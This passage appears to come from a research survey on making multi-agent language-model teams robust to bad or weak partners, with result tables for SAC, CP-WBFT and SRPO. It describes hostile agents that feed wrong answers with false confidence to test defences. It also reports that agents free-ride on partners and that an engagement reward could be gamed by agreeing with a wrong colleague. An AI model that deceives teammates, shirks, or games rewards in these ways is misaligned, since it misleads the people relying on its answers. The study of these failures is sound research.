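Most of their tests used seven agents with F = 3. The paper counts three agents as Byzantine, but only one was hostile. The other two were weaker models that followed the procedure honestly. Lamport and colleagues' two-thirds rule does not forbid success with three bad agents in seven, because it applies only to methods that guarantee agreement no matter what the bad agents do, and SAC offers no such guarantee. The table shows the accuracy of the four strong agents before and after six rounds of discussion in a fully connected team.

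| Mathematics test | Strong agents | Hostile agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% to 47% | 68% to 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

SAC limited the damage far better than CP-WBFT did. But the strong agents' starting figures, which measure how well they did alone, show that they would have done better to ignore everyone in three of the four tests. They could have done so because each agent had the whole problem. The weaker honest agents gained more from the discussion. On MATH-500, their accuracy rose from 42% to 55%.

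The hostile agents repeated answers from a weaker model and claimed complete confidence, which exploits CP-WBFT's main weakness. A harder test of SAC would use attackers that write convincing but wrong solutions. Scoring also adds many calls to a language model. With seven agents and six rounds, SAC makes 91 calls for each question, compared with seven if every agent answers once.

### Training language models together

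A search in October 2026 found no work from that year that trains language models jointly with a coordination reward and then pairs them with a bad partner. Each of the closest studies lacks part of that test. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), for example, the agents learn from a single reward for the team's success or failure, with no separate reward for coordination.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a weak partner in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, but did not reward coordination. They trained pairs of models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. Their method, SRPO, applies the kind of risk aversion that Gonzales and colleagues studied, by training each agent against a simulated adversary that is penalised for straying far from the real partner's behaviour. They then paired the trained models with a small model that had not been trained this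 way.

| Trained model | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy after SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Qu and colleagues trace part of the problem to free-riding, where an agent leaves the work to its partner. In a two-cook game with a cost for moving, standard training always produced one cook that did little, and that cook failed when paired with another like it. An adversary that can make the partner stop working gives each agent a reason to do its share, which can reduce over-reliance without making the agent give up on cooperation.

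*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) also trains agents to cooperate and tests them against greedy partners. But its agents play two-player games with separate rewards, so a greedy partner is a rival with its own interests rather than a failing teammate. MAPoRL, a 2025 method described in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses something closer to a coordination objective, a reward designed to teach language models to make decisions together.

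*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives the clearest example of a reward for interaction itself. During training, the agents stopped discussing one another's reasoning and gave only their final answers, so the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical". An agent could earn this reward by agreeing with a colleague who is wrong, because the reward depends on signs of engagement and not on whether the engagement helps.
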